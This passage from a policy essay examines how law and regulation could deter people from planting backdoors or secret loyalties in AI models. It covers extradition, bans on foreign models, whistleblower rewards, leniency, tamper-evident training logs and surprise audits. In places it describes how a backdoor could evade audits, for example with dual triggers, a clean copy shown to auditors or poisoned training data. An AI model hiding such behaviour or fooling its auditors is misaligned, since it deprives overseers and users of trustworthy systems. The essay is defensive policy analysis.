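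Like the Budapest Convention, it requires members to outlaw unauthorised interference with data and computer systems, which should help satisfy dual criminality for many backdoors. A member that won't extradite a citizen because of their nationality must, on request, submit the case to its own prosecutors. But those prosecutors don't have to bring charges if they find the evidence weak, and a government that had ordered the backdoor would presumably make sure they reached that conclusion.

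Members must also help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. This gives a legislature a practical reason to set the maximum sentence for planting a backdoor at four years or more, but no reason to set it at twenty. Critics of the treaty object most to this duty. Human rights groups and technology companies warn that a repressive government could make criticising its leaders punishable by four years in prison, then ask other countries for its critics' data. Members can refuse a request that they believe is politically motivated, but they don't have to. Security researchers fear that the treaty's protection for good-faith work is too vague to stop countries from prosecuting them.

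In a 2015 UN report, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should protect the supply chain for technology products and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". A backdoored AI model would fit that phrase well. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report, but the norm is voluntary. There are no inspectors or penalties, and each government judges for itself which hidden functions are harmful.

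Voluntary norms can still matter if states enforce them in other ways. The essay *Attribution by Indictment* describes the American charges as a way to define and enforce norms of state behaviour through domestic criminal law. That requires other countries to believe that the prosecuting state follows the norms too.

### Governments plant backdoors too

For decades, more than 120 governments bought encryption machines from a Swiss company called Crypto AG. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF used an internal CIA history to reveal that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies had many of the machines built so that their codebreakers could read the customers' messages. The customers included Iran, Argentina and several NATO allies. German intelligence sold its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained the owner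 until 2018, so it still owned Crypto AG when American experts agreed to the norm against harmful hidden functions.

Nobody is known to have gone to prison for rigging Crypto AG's machines, but one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, was jailed because of them. Iran arrested him in 1992 on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months, until the company paid about $1 million for his release. By all accounts he had not known that the machines were rigged. An AI company's local staff could face the same danger if a foreign government suspected a backdoor in the company's model, since they are the only people that government's police can reach.

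Governments have strong reasons not to make planting backdoors punishable everywhere. The CIA's history described Crypto AG as a triumph, and few intelligence services would give up a similar opportunity in an AI model used by a rival's ministries. Few governments would therefore sincerely support a treaty that required them to hand over their own officers for planting backdoors.

Other countries can also respond to American charges by charging American officials. No adversary had done so when Hinck and Maurer wrote in 2020, though they thought one might. In April 2025, police in Harbin, China, offered a reward for three alleged agents of the US National Security Agency, whom they accused of attacking the computers of the Asian Winter Games. Chinese state media added that the agency had apparently activated backdoors in Microsoft Windows. China published little evidence. The three are as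 unlikely to appear in a Chinese court as most Chinese officers are to appear in an American one.

### Keeping suspect products out

If a country can't punish foreign offenders, it can refuse to use their products. This requires no extradition, proof of guilt or cooperation from anyone else. It worked for the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. According to the CIA's history, neither ever bought from Crypto AG, because they suspected its ties to the West.

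In early 2025, Australia, Taiwan and several American states banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices. Their main worry was that users' data would go to China. A company can avoid that problem by downloading DeepSeek's weights and running the model on its own computers, but any backdoor in the weights would remain.

The November 2026 report on open-weight models by the Republican chairs of two House committees goes further, recommending that Chinese models be barred from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and that American open-weight models be built up to replace them. The chairs warn that if companies depend on Chinese models, removing them would take years. That is a good argument for acting early where a backdoor could do great damage, such as in power grids.

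Banning AI models by country of origin does little to deter backdoors. Suppose a Chinese company earns $100 million a year from American customers and thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will discover a backdoor in its model. If the United States bans only companies caught planting one, the backdoor costs the company an expected $10 million a year in sales. If the United States has already banned all Chinese models, the company has no American sales left to lose, and the ban treats honest companies no better than dishonest ones. The ban still protects Americans, as prison protects the public from people who can't be deterred. It also makes a backdoor less worth planting, because fewer valuable targets will use the model. If companies could escape the ban by allowing thorough inspections, they would have a reason to be honest, provided the inspections could find a well-hidden backdoor.

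Even the lost sales may be small for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights for free. Most of the cost of a ban would fall on the American companies that chose Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to adapt. Large firms such as Airbnb can probably afford to switch, but a start-up that has built its product on a Chinese model may not be able to.

The cost of excluding a foreign supplier can fall on its domestic customers, as America's removal of Huawei equipment from its telephone networks shows. Small rural carriers had bought much of the equipment because it was inexpensive. The Federal Communications Commission estimated that replacing equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, would cost about $5 billion. Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion and did not authorise the rest until December 2024. Software is cheaper to replace than radio masts,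 but an AI model that has been adapted and renamed is much harder to find.

Exclusion can also weaken later penalties, because a company that has already lost its American customers and suppliers has less to fear from an American court. As Frank describes, Huawei responded to years of American restrictions by moving into chipmaking, and it now supplies China with an alternative to the American company Nvidia.

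China has used the same approach against Nvidia. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chips.

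The suspicion had some basis. A bill in Congress would have required advanced chips to verify their location, to prevent smuggling into China. Such a feature would not be a backdoor if the law and the manufacturer described it openly, but Chinese customers would have to trust that it did nothing else. China also had a commercial motive, because every H20 that a Chinese company didn't buy was a potential sale for Huawei. American officials face the same doubt about their motives when they restrict Chinese models while promoting American ones. Without published evidence, outsiders can't easily tell a security measure from protection for local industry.

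Excluding foreign models also does not stop a foreign intelligence service from planting a backdoor in a domestic one. If American agencies used only American models, Chinese intelligence would have more reason to recruit an engineer at an American laboratory or to poison the web pages used to train the laboratory's models. An engineer in California could at least be prosecuted in an American court.

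## What raises the chance of being caught, and does it deter better?

Raising the chance of being caught probably deters better than harsher penalties, at least for companies and groups. American companies cheated less on their accounts and taxes once insiders could earn money by reporting them, and kitchens took less care over food safety when inspectors began announcing their visits. Nobody has tested these measures on AI backdoors, and some of them are useless against someone who works alone and tells nobody.

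### Protecting insiders who report

An insider can reveal that a backdoor exists, name the person behind it and testify that it was deliberate. Suppose five people know that an executive has ordered a secret loyalty, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a report makes tracing 90% likely and proof of intent 80% likely, and the chance of bringing the executive to court stays at 90%, the chance of punishment rises from the earlier guess of 4% to about 27%. To get the same expected sanction with the chance still at 4%, a legislature would have to make the sentence more than six times as long. But colleagues don't decide independently, and at Volkswagen a whole team kept quiet for years.

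Speaking up can also be expensive. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to promise never to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. In most cases, American law protects private-sector employees only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. An engineer who reported a secret loyalty in the company's product might not be protected, because building one may not be illegal.

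The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close this gap. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers who lost their jobs for reporting could get them back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who has found a few odd documents in the training data could hardly show a danger on that scale. Late amendments also narrowed who is protected, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

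Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and had not moved a year later. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, was still calling for Congress to pass the Act. In September New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Anonymity offers weak protection, though, if the employer knows that only three people had access to the secret.

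### Paying them

Rewards give insiders something to gain from reporting, beyond the protection that limits their losses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. In the 2025 fiscal year it awarded over $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The US tax authority, the IRS, has recovered more than $8 billion with informants' help since 2007 and paid them over $1.4 billion (IRS, 2026).

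Those totals don't show whether anyone else stopped cheating. Better evidence comes from the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf when it is overcharged and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied four groups of lawsuits over Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. He compared spending on the disputed treatments with spending on similar treatments that the lawsuits didn't cover. The lawsuits produced $1.9 billion in settlements and also saved $18.9 billion over five years, because providers billed for fewer of the disputed treatments. Running the whole system cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018.

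Whistleblower rewards also seem to deter accounting fraud. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly covered by the SEC's rewards with companies already covered by state reward laws. Fraud became 12% to 22% less likely in the newly covered group. In a separate analysis, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, Lee estimated the effect at about 7%. She looked for warning signs in the accounts, such as inflated sales, so her result doesn't depend on who got caught.

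These results probably overstate how much rewards would help against backdoors, because one person might plant a backdoor alone, whereas many clerks and nurses may see the records of a billing fraud. The programmes also combine rewards with heavy penalties (up to three times the false claims, in Medicare cases), so the studies can't show how well rewards would work alone.

A reward for reporting backdoors would also need a different source of money. The government could recover little from an engineer who plants a backdoor, so a percentage of the recovery would be worth almost nothing. The False Claims Act might already help when the government is the customer. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software, and the former employee who sued received $1.9 million. An employee of a company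 that sold the government a secretly loyal model might be able to bring a similar case. In other cases the government would have to offer a fixed sum large enough to compete with AI salaries and foreign bribes.

A large fixed reward could tempt someone to plant a backdoor and then pretend to discover it. Planting one can cost $30, and investigators may be unable to trace it. The government should therefore pay only when the information identifies the culprit, and reduce or refuse payment to anyone who took part. The SEC cut four awards in 2025 because the informant had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. Payment can also come too late to support an engineer who has lost a job. The IRS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025) explains that informants generally wait several years, because the taxpayer's appeals must run out first.

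False reports are another drawback. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that only 30% of the False Claims Act lawsuits they studied ended in settlements, which suggests that many had little merit. But in the 2021 version of the paper, they found that a larger share of lawsuits settled when court decisions increased the possible rewards, so more money apparently attracted more lawsuits, including some good ones.

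Some companies will respond to whistleblower rewards by moving. In 2010 New York extended its rewards to cover corporate tax fraud. Companies' effective state tax rates then rose by 7.1% on average compared with similar companies in neighbouring states, according to Texas McCombs' *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off*. However, *The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that the companies that could relocate most cheaply closed sites in New York and avoided as much tax as before. Moving an AI laboratory's staff is harder than closing a small office, and rewards can also be offered to people abroad. The SEC receives tips from many countries, including China. A contractor in Shanghai could reveal a backdoor for money even if no American court could try whoever planted it, though China might treat the contractor as a spy.

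### Leniency for the first to confess

Someone who helped plant a backdoor may want to report it but fear prison. The US Justice Department deals with the same problem in price-fixing cartels by offering leniency. Under a policy it revised in 1993, the first company to confess can escape criminal charges, along with employees who cooperate, while the others face fines and prison. After the revision, applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. In 1999 the French company Rhône-Poulenc paid no criminal fine for its part in a worldwide vitamin cartel because it had confessed, but its Swiss partner Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million.

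A rise in confessions could mean that there were more cartels. In a 2009 study of 20 years of American cases, the economist Nathan Miller found that discoveries rose soon after the new leniency policy, then fell below their earlier level. We would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Better hiding could also explain the later fall, but conspirators can't easily hide a cartel from each other.

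Leniency works only if there is a serious penalty to escape. Let p be the chance that investigators catch a silent conspirator unaided, b the chance that a partner confesses first, S the sentence, and C the cost of confessing, such as a lost career, measured in years of prison. If a partner's confession makes conviction certain, and the person who confesses first avoids prison, it pays to confess when:

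[b + (1 − b) × p] × S > C

With p at 4%, b at 20% and C at one year, the bracketed term is 0.232. Under a three-year sentence, a conspirator who stays silent then faces an expected 0.7 years, which is less than the one year they face by confessing. Under a ten-year sentence they face 2.3 years, so confessing is better. The partner can do the same calculation, which makes each of them more afraid that the other will confess. If b rises to 50%, any sentence over about two years makes confessing better. A heavier penalty can therefore raise the chance of punishment here, whereas it usually lowers that chance by encouraging offenders to hide. But ten years is already enough to favor confessing in this example, so the argument doesn't support twenty.

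A laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, published in 2015, supports this reasoning. Higher fines discouraged participants from forming cartels even when the authorities could not catch them unaided. The participants seem to have feared betrayal, and the fines deterred more strongly when someone who confessed could escape punishment.

This does not work on a lone offender, who has no partner who might confess first. In that case b is zero, and the sentence in the example would have to exceed 25 years before confessing became the better choice. Leniency would therefore work best against an executive who needs engineers or a spy who recruits an employee. Executives could respond by dividing the work so that no engineer understands it, or by giving it to AI agents. Leniency also lets a guilty person go free. A legislature could limit this by denying leniency to whoever ordered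 the backdoor, although that person would then have no reason to confess.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

When no human witness exists, investigators need records. A tamper-evident log is one that reveals any later change. It relies on a hash function H, which turns any text into a short digital fingerprint. The fingerprint h of each new entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

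The developer can log who changed the training code, which data files were used and where they came from, and can save copies of the model during training. Each day the developer sends the log's latest fingerprint to an outside body, which can't read the log from it. If an engineer later deletes Tuesday's entry, every fingerprint from Tuesday on changes and no longer matches the outside copies.

Storing a complete record of training data costs little next to a training run worth over $100 million. Developers have other reasons to object, because the record would be very useful to a copyright holder suing them, and stricter controls slow researchers down. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the market alone will lead companies to invest enough in such defences.

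A log can still be false from the start. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that a verifier rerun parts of the training from saved copies and check whether the results match. The developer must also fix the random numbers in advance, which would make it harder to hide a backdoor by tampering with them. If someone altered one of 1,000 stretches of training, an auditor who reran 50 at random would have only a 5% chance of picking the altered one. Rerunning also wouldn't expose poisoned text that the developer had accurately recorded.

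When only one kind of misconduct leaves a reliable record, people may shift to another, as appears to have happened with American truck drivers. In December 2017 the government required nearly all trucks to carry electronic devices that log working hours and are hard to manipulate. Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* describes a study that compared small firms with large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. Firms with one truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on hours, but 26% more for unsafe driving such as speeding. Drivers were apparently trying to cover more miles in their permitted hours, and crashes did not fall. An engineer who can't alter a training log might similarly poison data at an outside supplier that keeps no log.

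### Punishing missing records

Proving that a log is missing is much easier than proving who planted a backdoor and why. In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation already carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the usual maximum for a first offence of damaging a computer. But that law doesn't oblige AI companies to create training logs. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers preserve records after an incident, which is too late if they have already deleted the important ones. A duty to keep logs from the first day of training would let regulators act even if they never found a backdoor.

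The penalty for a missing log has to be large enough to matter. An executive who faces a 50% chance of ten years in prison if the log survives would rather let the company pay a $1 million fine for losing it. But a five-year sentence for every missing log would be cruel to an honest company whose storage had failed. A better rule might bar a company from selling a model to the government, or using it in critical infrastructure, unless the model's records are complete. The regulator wouldn't have to prove bad intent, and the company would lose more on its most valuable models.

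As with other penalties for covering up a crime, this can lead to more concealment, since an offender may forge the log instead. Tabbach and Nussim find that regulation which makes avoidance harder or more expensive beforehand does not have this drawback. Examples include daily fingerprints held by an outside body and a requirement that the cloud company renting out the computers keep its own record of each training run. Combining these measures with prison for deliberate forgery would be reasonable, as long as the outside records make forgery likely to fail.

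Incident reporting would help investigators who don't yet have a reason to suspect a crime. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury, so a company that found a dormant backdoor usually wouldn't have to report it. A broader reporting duty would need some protection for honest mistakes. American pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, but deliberate or criminal acts don't qualify. A similar rule would give developers less reason to hide a strange bias they found in their own model.

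### Inspections without warning

Warning people of an inspection can undermine it. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, began checking hospital and nursing home kitchens by scheduled video call. They still visited most other kitchens unannounced. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 kitchens that switched to video with 13,660 that didn't.

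A camera misses things that a visitor would see, but for five rules staff had to demonstrate compliance with a thermometer or test strips, whether the inspection was by video or in person. Inspectors found 53% fewer violations of these rules by video, and the difference disappeared when surprise visits returned. Staff had evidently fixed problems just before the call. Across all rules, video inspections found 41% fewer violations, but the first surprise visits afterwards found 28% more than before the pandemic. This suggests that kitchens had become less careful between inspections because they no longer feared a surprise visit.

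Some evidence does favor announcing inspections in advance. American officials announce most of their large roadside truck inspections months ahead. *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* (Gordon, 2022) describes research by Andrew Balthrop and Alex Scott, who found that 14% to 16% of one-truck firms stayed off the road on those days. Yet announcing an equipment inspection reduced maintenance violations by 1.8% over two months, because large firms repaired their trucks beforehand. Unannounced inspections had no such wider effect. Warning therefore helps to get ordinary faults repaired, but it helps much less with deliberate concealment, because the offender can use the time to hide the evidence.

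An AI company with notice of an audit could hand over a clean copy of a model while customers used another. Auditors should therefore take the weights without warning from the computers that serve customers, and compare their fingerprint with the one in the log. If companies must keep every version they release, auditors could find a backdoor in an earlier version even if the company removed it from the current one before the inspection. Surprise audits with full access are intrusive, though, and they give more people a chance to steal the weights. Letting auditors work only on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of theft.

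An offender could also design a backdoor to evade the tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that needs two triggers at once, such as American-style code and a company name that never appears in the laboratory's evaluations. Auditing more often wouldn't expose it if the tests stayed the same. Makofske cites an experiment in which doubling inspections at Indian factories led to more citations for violations but didn't reduce average emissions.

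In the theoretical model in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016), heavier punishment can lower the amount of monitoring an organisation is able to sustain, which may weaken deterrence. Outsiders can't observe how much misconduct there is, so they can't tell whether an auditor who finds no backdoors searched well or hardly searched at all. A severe law makes a finding of no backdoors easier to believe. Secretly adding harmless test backdoors to some of the AI models would show which auditors were looking.

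### Who should inspect the government's models?

Good inspections also need an inspector who wants to find the problem. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that agencies under the president have no incentive to look for models secretly loyal to the president. It also fears that companies might build in such loyalty without being asked, because the executive branch has so much power over them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, and the government controls chip exports and enforces competition law. A company that knows which answers official testers prefer may train its model to give them.

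The Foundation cites as a precedent the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful.

The Foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator that answers to Congress, either inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, or as a new body. It would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would publish its results where possible. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial models that congressional staff already use. Companies might welcome such an evaluator, because they could tell an official who wanted a secret loyalty that the evaluator would find it. That would be partly a bluff,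 because auditors often miss hidden behaviour even when they have access to a model's weights.

The executive branch has some incentive to look for secret loyalties, since a president from the other party would gladly expose a predecessor's secretly loyal model, and an archive of old versions would make this possible. But it could be years before such a president takes office, and the loyalty might have helped the predecessor's party stay in power. Congress isn't neutral either. When the president's party controls it, its leaders may not want to investigate, and they might like a model that favours them. The GAO is somewhat independent of both because its head serves a single 15-year term.

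The Constitution also limits what such an evaluator could do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to the head of the GAO, because Congress can remove them from office. The GAO could therefore test models and report on them, but probably couldn't order a company to withdraw one or prosecute anybody. Prosecution would be up to the Justice Department, which answers to the president and has a policy against charging a sitting president. For a president who commits this offense, the evaluator would raise the chance of discovery far more than the chance of punishment. Discovery alone could still deter, because a secret loyalty loses most of its value once people know about it.
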